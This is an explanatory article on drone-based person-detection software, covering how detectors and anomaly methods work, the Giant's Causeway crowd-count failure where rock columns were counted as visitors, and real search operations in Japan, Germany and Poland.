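# When drone software confuses rocks with people: the evidence and its consequences for search, military and surveillance use

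## How software decides that something in a drone image is a person

Person detection from the air is the use of software to find people in drone photographs and video. Rescue teams use it to look for lost hikers, and police forces and armies use it for surveillance. They use it mainly because drones produce so many images. A drone survey of a wide search area yields between 1,000 and 50,000 images, according to Murphy and Manzini (2023) in *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue*, and someone has to check each one for a person who may be lying under a tree or caked in mud. Searchers call this work "squinting". It is slow, and tired searchers overlook things, so a program that picks out the few images worth checking is appealing.

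These programs sometimes report people where there are only rocks, bushes or branches, and sometimes miss people who are in plain view. The false reports are better known because of a British government study of March 2026, in which a crowd-counting program mistook the basalt columns of the Giant's Causeway for visitors. Understanding either error requires knowing what the software does with an image and how small a person is in it.

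### From photograph to reported box

Most of these programs are detectors. A detector marks each object of a given kind that it finds in an image, normally with a rectangular box, and gives each box a number called a confidence score. It learns what a person looks like from examples. People draw boxes by hand around every person in a large set of images, and a training procedure adjusts the internal numbers of a neural network until its boxes come close to the hand-drawn ones. Dumenčić, Lanča and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment*, did this with photographs of 28 volunteers on Učka, a mountain in Croatia. Three people labelled the images independently and two others checked the labels. The network had already been trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

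In use, the software first cuts the photograph into overlapping tiles. The network used for the Učka photographs took squares of 512 by 512 pixels. The widest photographs measured 5280 by 2970 pixels, which works out at about 90 tiles each with an overlap of at least 100 pixels. The alternative is to shrink the whole photograph until it fits, but this makes small people too small to detect. For *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) had a pilot film a walker from about 117 m in video 3840 pixels wide, and counted how often the walker was among a detector's 16 highest-scoring finds. This happened in 1.8% of frames when they shrank each frame to 640 pixels, and in 91.7% when they split it into 24 full-resolution tiles. At 9 m the shrunken frames did better, with 69.2% against 3.8% for the tiles, presumably because a body that close is far larger in a tile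 than the bodies in the training images. The test used one walker in red on bright gravel, so the percentages will not carry over to other searches, but a setting that finds people at one height can evidently miss them at another.

Tiling became common after *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection* (2022), but it introduces a small error. Tiles overlap so that a body on the edge of one lies whole inside its neighbour. The network then draws one box round the whole body and another round the part in the other tile. A merging step reduces them to one only if they overlap enough. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the shared area is 41% of the combined area and the cut-off is 50%, so both boxes remain and one person produces a correct detection and a false one. Becker and colleagues also found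 that other methods often work better than tiling. On VisDrone, a large public set of drone images, a single pass over the whole image at 2048 pixels beat tiles with merged boxes for every detector they could train at that size. Detection improves when there are more pixels per person, and tiling is only one way to keep that number high.

The most common detectors in this field belong to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family. Their early layers turn a tile into maps of visual features, the middle layers combine those maps at several scales, and the last layers produce boxes with scores, all in one pass. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN take longer because they first propose regions that might hold an object and then classify each region. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 150 papers, reports that multi-stage detectors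 tend to overlook more objects, while single-stage detectors such as YOLO produce more boxes of lower quality.

Finally, the software discards every box whose score falls below a threshold and reports the rest. People choose this threshold. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, used 50% for one version of their detector and 60% for another on images from a search in Japan. Venkat and Anjali set a limit on false alarms per image, then chose the lowest threshold that stayed within that limit on images they had set aside for this purpose.

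### Precision and recall

A false positive, or false alarm, is a report of a person where there is none. A false negative, or miss, is a failure to report a person who is in the image. Precision is the share of reported finds that are people, and recall is the share of people in the images whom the detector reports. In an invented example, the same detector runs at two thresholds on a set of images containing 20 people.

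| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes reported | 50 | 15 |
| People found | 16 | 12 |
| False positives | 34 | 3 |
| False negatives | 4 | 8 |
| Precision | 16/50 = 32% | 12/15 = 80% |
| Recall | 16/20 = 80% | 12/20 = 60% |

The higher threshold removes 31 false alarms but misses four people the lower one found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious it is to miss a person and on how many boxes the operators have time to check. A precision figure is therefore of little use without the matching recall and the threshold used for both. Manzini and Murphy complain that researchers in this field rarely state their thresholds.

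The table does not count the rocks that the detector correctly did not report as people. Such a count would have no natural unit, since almost every patch of ground has no person in it. Precision also depends on how many people there are to find. If the same detector is used over a hillside with no people, every report is false. In real searches, people are so rare among the places examined that most alarms are false even with a good detector.

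### Anomaly detectors and thermal cameras

An anomaly detector does without pictures of people altogether. It flags pixels that are unlike their surroundings. The standard method is the Reed-Xiaoli algorithm, which Liu, Kyere and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time On-Drone Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Wilderness Search and Rescue*, adapted for a search team in Alaska. The software computes the average colour of the background, μ, and a covariance matrix K, which records how much each colour channel varies and how the channels vary together. For a pixel with colour values z it then computes the Mahalanobis distance:

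δ = √[(z − μ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (z − μ)]

This is the pixel's distance from the average, in units of the background's own variation. On a hillside that runs from yellow-green to dark green, another shade of green scores low, while a modest amount of red scores high. Pixels with δ above a chosen threshold count as anomalies. Many lone anomalies are noise from the sensor or the light, so a further step keeps only dense groups of anomalous pixels. In the less strict of two settings that Liu and colleagues tried, a group could form around a pixel only if all eight of its neighbours were also anomalous. Manzini and Murphy discarded groups of fewer than 209 pixels.

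A trained detector draws a box around what it classifies as a person, while an anomaly detector only marks groups of pixels whose colour is unusual. The cause may be a tarpaulin or a dropped jacket, and searchers may well want to know about the jacket. But an anomaly detector treats a person whose clothes match the moss as part of the background. Earth-toned clothing is a known problem in colour images for both kinds of software.

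Thermal cameras avoid the clothing problem by recording the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, and they work in the dark. A warm body on cool ground appears as a bright spot. But no single temperature identifies a person, because skin temperature changes with the surroundings. Burke, Rashman and colleagues (2018), in *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data*, therefore used a relative rule in a trial with students hiding in Tanzanian woodland. Their software kept the hottest 1% of pixels, which in their footage included 95% of the pixels that showed people. From these it selected spots that contrasted strongly with their immediate surroundings and measured 20 to 50 cm. The rule doesn't check for human shape, so anything hot enough and about the right size will pass. Liu and colleagues show a thermal image from a 2025 operation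 in Alaska in which the misleading warm spots were ducks. Thermal cameras can also miss people, because insulated clothing can hide a living person and a dead body soon gives off little heat. Murphy and Manzini say the best hours are morning and evening, when people and the ground differ most in temperature.

### How many pixels a person fills

Thermal cameras also tend to have far fewer pixels than colour cameras. For a camera that points straight down at level ground, the width of ground in the image is

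w = 2h · tan(θ/2)

where h is the drone's height and θ the angle of view. The camera in the Tanzanian trial had a 45° lens and images 640 pixels wide. At 70 m that gives 2 × 70 × tan(22.5°), or about 58 m of ground. Divide by 640 and each pixel covers 9 cm. This figure is the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. A body 50 cm across then spans five or six pixels, and the 20 cm at the bottom of Burke and colleagues' size range spans two. At 100 m the image takes in just under 83 m, each pixel covers 13 cm, and the same body shrinks to about four pixels one way and one or two the other. That is too few to draw a head or an arm.

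Colour cameras do much better. The widest-format camera on Učka had a horizontal angle of 64.7° and 5280 pixels, which at 70 m comes to 1.7 cm a pixel, or about 30 pixels across the same 50 cm. Dumenčić and colleagues measured how their detector's recall varied with ground sample distance. Recall was 0.95 at 0.5 to 1 cm, stayed at that level up to 2.5 cm, then fell to 0.78 at 3.5 to 4 cm, 0.62 at 5.5 to 6 cm and 0.14 at 6 to 6.5 cm. The last figure is doubtful because the drop from the neighbouring group is so sudden, and all the figures are inflated because the test images came from the same outing as the training images. The decline is still believable, but it does not transfer directly to thermal images, where a handful of pixels can stand out by brightness alone.

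In HERIDAL, a public set of aerial images of mountain terrain used to train many search detectors, the boxes around people average 64 pixels a side. *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search* (2026) shows a person at sea in a box of about 23 by 26 pixels, which is 0.03% of a frame 1920 pixels wide.

Small size also makes test scores more sensitive to slight errors in position. Many tests count a detection as correct only if the detector's box and the hand-drawn box share at least half of their combined area. If both boxes are five pixels square and one is shifted sideways by two pixels, they share 15 of 35 pixels, or 43%, so the detection is marked wrong even though it located the right person. Venkat and Anjali avoided this by requiring only that the centre of the detector's box fall inside the hand-drawn box, with a margin of 1.5 pixels.

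### The view from above

Search drones on survey flights usually take nadir images, with the camera pointing straight down, rather than oblique images, which are taken at a slant and show more of a body's side. From directly overhead, a standing person's legs are hidden beneath the trunk, and only the head and shoulders are visible, facing any direction. They form a compact, roughly round shape, like many other things on a hillside.

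Detectors trained on ordinary photographs are badly prepared for drone footage. In *Archangel*, Shen, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested several small YOLO detectors, trained only on COCO, on drone footage of people standing, kneeling or lying flat. The detectors did much better on people standing and very poorly on those lying down, which the researchers attributed to the make-up of COCO, where about 85% of the people stand. From high up, the detectors also tended to mistake traffic cones for people. Further training on aerial and computer-generated images helped a great deal, most of all with people lying flat, who matter most in a rescue. Nguyen and colleagues cite a similar loss on a larger scale. One well-known detector was half as accurate on VisDrone as on ground-level photographs, though the angle is only one of several reasons VisDrone is hard.

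Overhead views can be easier for detectors than slanted ones. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025) compared cameras tilted at 30° and 90° from heights of 30, 60 and 100 m, and detectors trained on images of that kind consistently did better looking straight down. In slanted views, objects hide one another and perspective distorts their sizes. The test covered objects in general, so it doesn't show whether the same is true for people. It does suggest that the match between the training images and the flight matters more than the angle itself. Murphy and Manzini similarly warn that a detector trained on straight-down images may not work on slanted ones.

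### Why the software never labels a person "rock"

A standard detector can label objects only with the categories it learned. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) explains that when an object fits none of them, the detector either assigns it one of those categories anyway or ignores it. Many search detectors have only one category, "person". They report a rock as a person if its score clears the threshold, and they report nothing if a real person's score falls short. They cannot label a person as a rock because they have no "rock" category. A detector with more categories can mislabel people. The maritime images mentioned above carry labels for people, boats, surfboards, lifebuoys and wood, and a detector trained on all five could label a swimmer as wood. Research on "open-set" detectors, including *Beyond Proposals* (2026), tries to add an "unknown" label, but so far neighbouring boxes on the same object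 often contradict each other.

The two errors look different to the operator. A false alarm puts a box on the screen, and someone opens the image, sees a boulder and moves on. This takes a few seconds, or longer if the picture is unclear and a ground team has to walk there. A miss produces no box, just like an image of bare ground. Manzini and Murphy's detector made both errors in the images from Japan, marking rocks and branches as people and failing to mark members of the search team. At that stage, the researchers checked by hand only the images in which it had drawn a box. In a test, both errors are easy to count because somebody has labelled every person beforehand. In a live search, operators can count the false alarms but not the misses, because nobody knows where the missing person is.

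## The Giant's Causeway visitor count

The Giant's Causeway, on the coast of Northern Ireland, is a natural pavement of about 40,000 basalt columns that formed from lava some 60 million years ago. Most are hexagonal, and visitors walk on them. Close to a million people come each year, according to Malay Mail's *Tourist coins pose giant problem at N. Ireland's famous causeway site* (2025).

The Department for Culture, Media and Sport wanted better ways to count people at places and events that need no ticket, to help it plan such events and judge whether they were worth the money. It had mostly relied on surveys, but people misremember what they attended, and a national survey provides little information about a single street parade. Between October 2023 and June 2025, the social research company Verian, the University of Glasgow and the AI company Faculty tried other kinds of data for the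 department: location records from phone apps, social media posts, the exercise app Strava and aerial video. They tested these on the Giant's Causeway, the British Museum, the Great North Run, a street procession in Bradford and public screenings of the Women's Euros football final. The results came out on 13 March 2026.

Medlock, Stock and colleagues (2026) say in *Capturing Engagement Numbers* that they included the Causeway because it is busy, drone video of it was already on sale, and its complicated background would challenge an object detector. They chose a hard case on purpose, so the result does not show how often such software fails on ordinary ground.

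### From drone video to a headcount

For the Causeway study, the researchers paid a small fee to license online video shot by other people rather than flying a drone themselves, and took 14 scenes from it. The video ran at 50 frames a second, so neighbouring frames were nearly identical. The researchers kept only four or five frames per second, which turns a ten-second scene into 40 or 50 still images. They ran Yolocrowd, a small YOLO detector for finding people in crowds, on each image, and it drew a green square round everything it identified as a person.

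Adding up all the squares would count the same visitor dozens of times. To prevent this, the researchers used the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), an older technique for matching images. SIFT picks out small distinctive patches, such as corners and spots, and describes each by the pattern of light and dark around it. These descriptions hardly change when the camera turns or moves closer, so matching them between two frames shows how the view has shifted. The researchers then drew polygons round the people they had already counted so as not to count them again in the next frame.

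They also had to allow for churn, the movement of people into and out of the scene. They assumed that about as many people arrived as left, and concluded that churn would barely affect the final count. This doesn't follow, because each new arrival adds to attendance even if the crowd stays the same size. If 100 people are on the rocks, and 50 leave while 50 others arrive, the crowd is still 100 but 150 people have visited.

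### Green squares on the rocks

None of this bookkeeping mattered, because the detector mistook individual rock columns for people and drew squares round them, as an image published by Medlock and colleagues shows. They printed "No Result" in place of the predicted attendance and left out any breakdown because of what they call "extreme overcounting".

The image shows that the error happened, but not how common it was. The researchers published neither the inflated count nor the number of columns in green squares, and they gave no confidence threshold. They also reported no hand count of the visitors in the scenes, so nobody can work out the detector's precision or recall.

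The recall is the more serious gap, because very little can be inferred about misses from an overcount. In a headcount, false positives add to the total and misses subtract from it, so the two can cancel. Suppose 100 visitors are in view, and the software finds 60 of them and marks 40 columns as people. It reports the correct total of 100 but has missed 40 people. At the Causeway the total was far too high, so false positives must have outnumbered misses, but the software may still have missed many visitors. A tourism official could accept those misses if the total were right, but a search team could not.

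SIFT could not have corrected the count, because it matches patches of any kind, and rocks are easier to match than walkers since they don't move. It may even have let the error grow. If the detector marked the same columns in every frame, the polygons would ensure that each column was counted only once. But detectors often mark different objects from one frame to the next, and each newly marked column would be added to the total. In a hypothetical ten-second scene with 100 columns marked in the first frame and 20 new ones in each of the next 39, the count would include 880 false visitors.

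### An explanation nobody tested

Medlock and colleagues argue that the detector failed because the columns and visitors have similar contours, shadows and colours when seen from above, and because it had not learned from scenes like the Causeway. They first write that the training data "may not include enough examples" of such places, but later state without qualification that it lacks them. They describe no inspection of the training images and no experiment to test either explanation.

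The explanation is still plausible. Seen from overhead, the top of a column has a roundish outline much like a person's. Distribution shift, a mismatch between the training images and the images in use, is a familiar cause of such errors. The site also has about 40,000 columns, so a detector that marked just 1% of them as people would add 400 false visitors to the count.

Other explanations also fit the published evidence. The researchers may have set the threshold so low that almost anything with a strong outline passed. They may have shrunk the frames until people and columns were both blobs a few pixels wide. The licensed video may have been poor. Simple tests would have helped separate these possibilities. The researchers could have run the detector on frames with no visitors, at several thresholds and image sizes, and on people on a plain beach, filmed from the same height. If it did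 well on the beach but still marked columns at every sensible setting, the evidence that the rocks caused the errors would be much stronger.

Medlock and colleagues also report, in their summary of the whole project, that the Causeway footage came with no time period, so they could not estimate churn. The aim was to estimate visits over a year, and even a perfect count of everyone in the 14 undated clips would not have provided that.

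They are also inconsistent about what to do next. In the Causeway case study, they warn against using the method there without first training the detector on considerably more data, which implies that more data might help. But in the summary, they list aerial counting in "atypical locations" among the uses that do not merit further development.

### What Yolocrowd learned from

The case study does not link to the detector's code. The obvious candidate is YOLO-CROWD, an open-source program that a developer put on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2023. Its documentation appears in Ecosyste.ms' *YOLO-CROWD* (2023), and its name and description match those in the case study. Maltby (2026) also mentions YOLO-CROWD in *How we built crowd counting models for unticketed events*, an article on Faculty's website.

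The developer trained a modified version of YOLOv5s, a small general-purpose detector, on a set of crowd images from the dataset site Roboflow. The documentation includes the set's name but no description of the pictures, so it is unclear whether they included drone footage or bare rock. Several of the modifications deal with small or partly hidden faces, which are problems for a camera that views a crowd from the front or at a slant. A camera pointing straight down captures hardly any faces. This suggests that the viewpoint, as well as the rock, differed from what was in the training images, though this is only an inference from the design.

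The image size is another possible cause. The developer's training command sets it to 416 pixels. If the Causeway researchers shrank a frame 3840 pixels wide to that width, a visitor 40 pixels across would shrink to about four. Medlock and colleagues do not report the size they used.

The developer's own test results are more informative. Precision was 0.756 and recall was 0.424, so about one find in four was false and more than half the people were missed. For every 1,000 people in the test images, the detector would report about 561 finds, of which 424 would be people and 137 would not. The software therefore undercounts badly on the developer's images, yet it greatly overcounted at the Causeway. Unless the researchers used a far lower threshold than the developer did, the reversal must come from the footage, which gives some support to their explanation. It doesn't show whether the rocks,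 the angle or the picture quality caused the overcount.

### The same method in Bradford

The researchers used aerial video at only one other place. On 24 August 2024 a street theatre company led seven larger-than-life giraffes through Bradford, as part of the city's City of Culture programme, and the organisers supplied two minutes of drone video. Medlock and colleagues ran Yolocrowd on it, along with DM-count, a program that estimates crowd density instead of marking individuals. Yolocrowd generally came closer to a team member's count by eye. Both programs had trouble with shadow, darkness, smoke and confetti. The final estimate was 3,052 people, 23.7% below the organisers' figure of 4,000.

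This result is much better than "No Result", but it is weak evidence that the detector worked. The organisers' figure of 4,000 was an estimate from footfall counts. The researchers also assumed a churn of 50% between shots, with no data on how the crowd behaved, and they note that this assumption brought their figure to within 25% of the organisers'. They suggest that a lower churn rate might improve accuracy, because some spectators probably stayed for the whole event. But lower churn means fewer newcomers in each shot and a smaller total, which would move the estimate of 3,052 further from 4,000. False positives and misses could also have partly offset each other in the total.

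Yolocrowd evidently did not fail on all drone video, since the team checked it by eye on the Bradford footage and found it usable over a city street. This makes a general failure on drone video a less likely explanation for the Causeway result. However, rock was only one of several differences between the two cases. The Bradford crowd was dense and slow-moving, and the footage was of good quality and showed a known event.

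The other case studies add nothing on aerial counting. The British Museum is indoors, and the researchers used no aerial video for the Great North Run or the football screenings. The London Marathon, which also comes up in the documents, was only an example of an event for which one might search old social media posts. The whole published record of the method therefore consists of two places. The summary report has these percentage errors for them:

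| Method | Giant's Causeway | Bradford procession |
|---|---|---|
| Phone locations | 9.5% | 85% |
| Social media posts | 235% | 56.1% |
| Aerial video | Not viable | 23.7% |

The Causeway and Bradford case studies each mistakenly report the other's social media results. The Causeway document also introduces its methods as ways to predict attendance in Bradford. Both documents have the same sentence about 14 scenes and four to five frames a second. The researchers may have cut both sets of video into 14 scenes, but the number may equally be left over from copying.

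### Counting phones instead

The phone method did far better at the Causeway. It used no images, so the background could not affect the count. The researchers obtained location data from Huq, a company that collects it from phone apps, then drew a boundary round the site and counted the devices inside it each day. They weighted the devices by their owners' home counties, because the apps are more popular in some places than others. Then they fitted a model to the known annual visitor numbers of 251 British attractions and used it to estimate visits.

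Their reported error of 9.5% is a median over the years 2020 to 2023, so the error could have been considerably larger in some years. They do not state whether they used the Causeway's own visitor numbers to fit the model, which would have made the test easier. The shortest period the method can cover is 24 hours, so unlike a camera, it can't show a warden how many people are on the rocks this afternoon.

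The attendance figures behind the 9.5% are strange. Medlock and colleagues put the Causeway at 660,000 visitors in 2023, yet they compare the phone estimate of 2.7 million with an "actual" attendance of 2.87 million. The use of medians could explain part of the gap, but at the British Museum the pandemic years pull the median down, giving an "actual" figure of 2.71 million against the 5.8 million visits that Medlock and colleagues report for 2023. The Causeway's supposed median is more than four times its 2023 figure. Group Leisure and Travel reports that visits there rose by 57% in 2023, which implies about 420,000 the year before. A total of 2.87 million would have placed the Causeway just behind the Science Museum, eighth in the 2023 ranking of attractions in Museums and Heritage.

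The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point. A median of 287,000 would fit if the busier of the two earlier years had about 154,000 visits, which is believable during a pandemic. The reported average error of 20,503 people is also more plausible with that median, since it is about 7% of 287,000 but less than 1% of 2.87 million. If the decimal point is misplaced, the 9.5% figure can still be correct, but the attendance totals are ten times too large. The contrast with the aerial method holds either way, because that method produced no usable figure.

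### How the story travelled

Most coverage followed John Campbell's BBC News NI article, *AI crowd counter confuses people with rock columns at Giant's Causeway*. Campbell got the main point right and added that the software was an open-source program for "crowd counting and face detection". That matches YOLO-CROWD's documentation, but it might lead readers to think of facial recognition, which identifies individuals and which the researchers did not use.

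Campbell credited the work to the University of Glasgow alone, leaving out Verian and Faculty. Great Walks' *AI crowd counter confuses people with rock columns* (2026) and Lyon's *Boulder dash* repeated this. Lyon also described the crowd counter as "sent to" the Causeway, but the researchers had bought existing video. Campbell also wrote that the researchers suggested the approach would work with much more training data and better footage. Medlock and colleagues had said only that they expected more training to improve performance in similar settings, and they had not tried it. Imaging and Machine Vision Europe's *Confused AI miscounts tourists at Giant's Causeway* attributes to the project's organisers the view that the detector "was trained on the wrong kind of footage", but they had qualified this with "may not".

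Neither Campbell nor Lyon mentioned that the same detector had given a tolerable count in Bradford, or that the Causeway clips had no dates. Faculty's own account was slanted in the detector's favour. Maltby, the company's director of public services, wrote in July 2026 of good results in Bradford and listed the Causeway among the test sites, but did not mention the columns. The department's data scientists had the models by then. In their guidance for government analysts, Medlock and colleagues recommend video for one-off events with large, fairly static crowds, but caution that the background at some events limits its use.

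## Real searches for missing people: failures and finds

Search teams have run person-finding software on photographs from real searches for missing people. Researchers who took part in two unsuccessful searches, in Japan and Germany, published how many images they had, how many the software flagged and what people saw when they checked them. The successful searches are harder to assess because, apart from one in Poland, the only accounts are press reports and announcements.

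### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, disappeared on 10 April 2023 on a mountain trail in southern Nara, Japan. Police searched for three days with 26 officers and helicopters, then stopped because, according to Murphy and Manzini, the terrain was dangerously steep and she had almost no chance of still being alive. They had decided against drones because the forest was so dense. Her family brought in private teams from the United States, who flew drones between 23 April and 15 May. They examined the pictures by eye and with Loc8, a commercial program that picks out unusual colours, and found no sign of her. On 3 May the family asked for help from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue, where Murphy and Manzini work.

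The drone teams collected 98.9 GB of imagery, comprising 128 photographs and 243 videos. Manzini and Murphy took two frames from each second of video, giving them 18,759 images including the photographs. The drones filmed some straight down from high above river beds, farmland and trails, and others sideways from below the treetops where the canopy hid the ground from above. The researchers cared most about the high views because they expected anything of interest in the low footage to be obvious to viewers.

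One of their two methods was the Reed-Xiaoli anomaly detector. It marks a few unusual pixels in almost every image, so they kept an image only if it contained between one and four groups of at least 209 such pixels. This left 5,234 images (28% of the total). They looked at them all and passed none to the search team.

These filters may have been too strict. The researchers first shrank every image to 1024 by 1024 pixels. If a video frame measured 3840 by 2160 pixels, a common size, each pixel of the shrunken image replaced about eight original ones. A group of 209 then covers about 1,650 original pixels, or a square 41 pixels on a side. That is smaller than HERIDAL's average box of 64 pixels a side, but a body fills only part of its box, and a sleeve showing under a branch would fill much less. The limit of four groups could also have removed a frame that showed her jacket along with several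 pieces of litter. Checking all 18,759 images by hand was impractical, so some limit was necessary, but Manzini and Murphy do not report checking a sample of the discarded images.

The other method was EfficientDet, a detector they trained on HERIDAL. They had rejected SARD, another public set of search images, because its heights, camera angles and poses were too unlike the footage from Japan. They had also dropped a YOLO detector that did badly in early tests. During the search, they ran a hastily trained version of EfficientDet to have results to share with the searchers, then trained it for longer and ran it again. They tested both versions on HERIDAL's test images only after the search ended. The precision and recall below use the older scoring rule, with a 50% threshold.

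| Version | Precision on HERIDAL | Recall on HERIDAL | Threshold in the search | Frames flagged in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 58.0% | 53.7% | 50% | 1,522 |
| Trained for longer | 78.6% | 84.0% | 60% | 1,377 |

The hasty version missed nearly half the people even in the benchmark photographs. The later version matched the best published detectors under a newer scoring rule for search images, with 82.8% precision and 91.4% recall. However, HERIDAL's test images come from the same collection as its training images, and detectors tend to do worse on unfamiliar terrain. The researchers also used a higher threshold in the search than in the test, which can only have lowered recall.

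The researchers looked through every flagged frame. At a minute each, the frames flagged by the later version alone would take about 23 hours to review. They sent four images to the search team. None appears to show a person, but each contains something odd that the researchers could not immediately explain. Wu-Murad was still missing when they published.

Rocks and tree limbs were especially common among the false alarms. The detector also marked bushes, and sometimes the coloured fringes that a lens produces near the edge of a photograph. It also routinely missed members of the search team. Manzini and Murphy show examples of these errors but do not count them, so there is no precision or recall figure for the search itself. Some of the 1,377 flagged frames may have shown searchers whom the detector marked correctly, so not all of them were necessarily false alarms.

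### Why a good benchmark score did not help

Manzini and Murphy blame the training images first. People in the public search data sets often wear clean, bright clothes and stand in the open or on a trail, and some hold a drone controller. Lost people tend to seek shelter and move downhill, and searchers often find them covered in mud. Backpacks and dropped clothing, which a search team would want to know about, are mostly absent from the data sets, or included as examples of what the detector should ignore. Manzini and Murphy also note that the drones flew at varying heights over mountains, so a person's size in pixels changed from one image to the next.

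Murphy and Manzini did not test any of these explanations, and some fit the errors better than others. The searchers whom the detector missed were alive and working, and had no reason to be hiding under leaves, so muddy clothing is a poor explanation for those misses. The varying size and the slanted views are better explanations. Clothing also doesn't explain why the detector mistook rocks for people. Murphy and Manzini add that the data sets cover too little variety of terrain, ground cover and weather, which is a more likely reason for a detector to make that mistake with unfamiliar rocks.

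Wu-Murad may not have been in any of the 18,759 images, so the failure to find her does not prove that the software missed her. The recorded flight positions suggest that the drones covered only part of the area, much of which was cliff or dense forest. The only evidence that the detector missed people comes from the searchers it failed to mark.

### The manhunt at Weitefeld

The German search began after the murder of a family in the village of Weitefeld on 6 April 2025. Police believed the suspect had fled into the surrounding forest, which covers 60 square kilometres. More than a thousand officers looked for him, and after three weeks the authorities concluded he was probably dead. *An aerial color image anomaly dataset for search missions* (Amala Arokia Nathan, Gessner and colleagues, 2026) describes the aerial search for his body.

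On 27 April the researchers flew a motor glider, rather than a drone, about 300 m above the highest ground and took 30,454 photographs. Each pixel covered about 4 cm, so an unobstructed body 50 cm across would span 12 or 13 pixels, but branches were nearly always in the way. The researchers judged automatic classification unrealistic and recruited 160 volunteers, including police officers and students, to look through the 10,659 photographs of the area that mattered most to the police.

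Each volunteer received overlapping batches of 110 consecutive images. As the aircraft moved, gaps in the foliage opened and closed, so something hidden in one photograph might be visible in the next. Volunteers could also switch to a masked version, in which a Reed-Xiaoli detector had blacked out everything except unusual colours. Eight computers produced the masks in about half an hour. The organisers warned volunteers not to rely on them, because they could highlight irrelevant things and omit important ones.

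In less than five days the volunteers reported 405 findings. The organisers judged 238 of them relevant, and the police inspected all 238 on 5 and 7 May. They cut their way into overgrown woodland and searched ponds with divers and sonar. The findings included an old barrel full of soil and a makeshift tent, possibly built by children. None led to the suspect. People had chosen all the places, with some help from the colour masks, so the wasted visits were largely due to human false alarms. Each visit took far more effort than checking a box on a screen.

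The suspect's body turned up on 5 August in an open field, about 200 m from where the flight plan had ended. He had died inside an underground concrete water pipe nearby, and heavy rain washed his body out. No software could have found him in photographs of the forest. The evidence about detectors comes from experiments that Amala Arokia Nathan and colleagues later ran on the images.

### What the software made of the German forest

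The researchers tested six anomaly detectors against the volunteers' findings. Three were statistical methods of the Reed-Xiaoli type, which use only the colours in the image. The other three used neural networks trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. The statistical methods could detect nearly every finding, but with a precision below 0.75%. The neural networks detected fewer than 30% of the findings, with a precision below 3.5%.

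These figures count pixels, so they are not comparable with the HERIDAL scores. Precision here is the share of flagged pixels that lie inside a box drawn round one of the findings. A finding counts as detected if even one flagged pixel falls inside its box, which makes a high detection rate easy to reach. The tent's box, for example, measures 74 by 68 pixels. A program that flagged one pixel in a thousand at random would have a 99% chance of detecting the tent, but would also flag about 50,000 pixels elsewhere in the photograph. Real detectors flag pixels in clumps, which lowers those odds, but a detection rate near 100% is still weak evidence that a method can direct searchers to the right place.

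The answer key is also flawed because it contains only what the volunteers noticed, so a detector's measured precision falls when it marks a real object that they all missed. The volunteers could consult Reed-Xiaoli masks while they worked, which may have biased the key towards objects that such methods detect. Amala Arokia Nathan and colleagues say the neural networks would probably improve with training on forest images.

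They also trained YOLOv12, a recent detector, to find persons, shelters, objects and "unknown" things in these photographs. Its confidence scores averaged 0.016% and never rose above 2.6%. At the 50% threshold used in the Japanese search, it would have reported nothing. EfficientDet in Japan, by contrast, marked too much, although it also missed people.

The researchers blame the trees, which hid all but a few pixels of many objects. The training data may also have contributed, because its 34,424 labelled views showed only 405 findings, photographed repeatedly from slightly different positions. A category such as "unknown" also has no typical appearance for a network to learn.

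Amala Arokia Nathan and colleagues point out that a tree stump may look suspicious by itself, but a volunteer who has seen hundreds of stumps in the same forest learns to ignore them. The detectors they tested judged pixels or small regions without considering the wider scene. The same weakness could explain why software flagged some of the rocks in Japan, where a person would soon have noticed that the hillside was full of similar rocks.

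### The find in Poland

On 28 June 2021 a 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease, who had had a stroke the day before, left his house in Cergowa, in south-eastern Poland. Rescuers on foot and on quad bikes searched overnight with a dog, and a drone team flew a thermal camera along the roads, but they did not find him. The next afternoon the rescuers photographed the fields and woods and analysed the pictures with SARUAV, a program that uses a neural network to find people in photographs taken from directly above. *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System*, by Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues, gives the fullest account of any successful search. Three of its five authors work for the company that makes SARUAV.

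SARUAV processed 782 photographs from four flights and produced 81 hits (4, 32, 22 and 23 per flight), each a pin on a map with the relevant images attached. The man was among the 32, and the program had marked him in all three photographs in which he appeared. At most 80 of the hits were false. An analyst checked all the hits in 6 minutes and 17 seconds, or less than five seconds each. The analyst recognised the man at 18:21, and rescuers reached him nine minutes later. He was alive and needed only minor medical help.

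The rescue could have come much sooner. The drone had photographed the man before 14:00, but the analyst stopped checking and did not resume until after 18:00, so his picture was on the laptop for most of the afternoon without anyone looking at it. Computing and checking the hits from that flight took about four minutes.

Conditions were favourable for spotting the man from the air. Murphy and Manzini, who compared the photograph with those from Japan, say he was in an open area, in a normal posture and able to walk. The last detail is doubtful, since Niedzielski and colleagues report that he walked with difficulty and, according to his family, could not get up after a fall. He was much harder to see from the ground. The coordinates in their account put him only about 265 m from where the rescuers had begun planning the search, but the grass was high and they thought a searcher could pass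 within two metres of him without noticing.

Niedzielski and colleagues also tested the program on ten flights over a total of 70 people, and it found 67. They counted a person as found if the program marked them in at least one of several overlapping photographs. This is a reasonable measure for a search, but it is easier to score well on than recall per image. If a detector has a 70% chance of marking a person in each photograph and its errors are independent, it will mark that person at least once in three photographs 97% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because the same branch or awkward pose may cause the detector to miss the person in all three. The published test results omit false hits.

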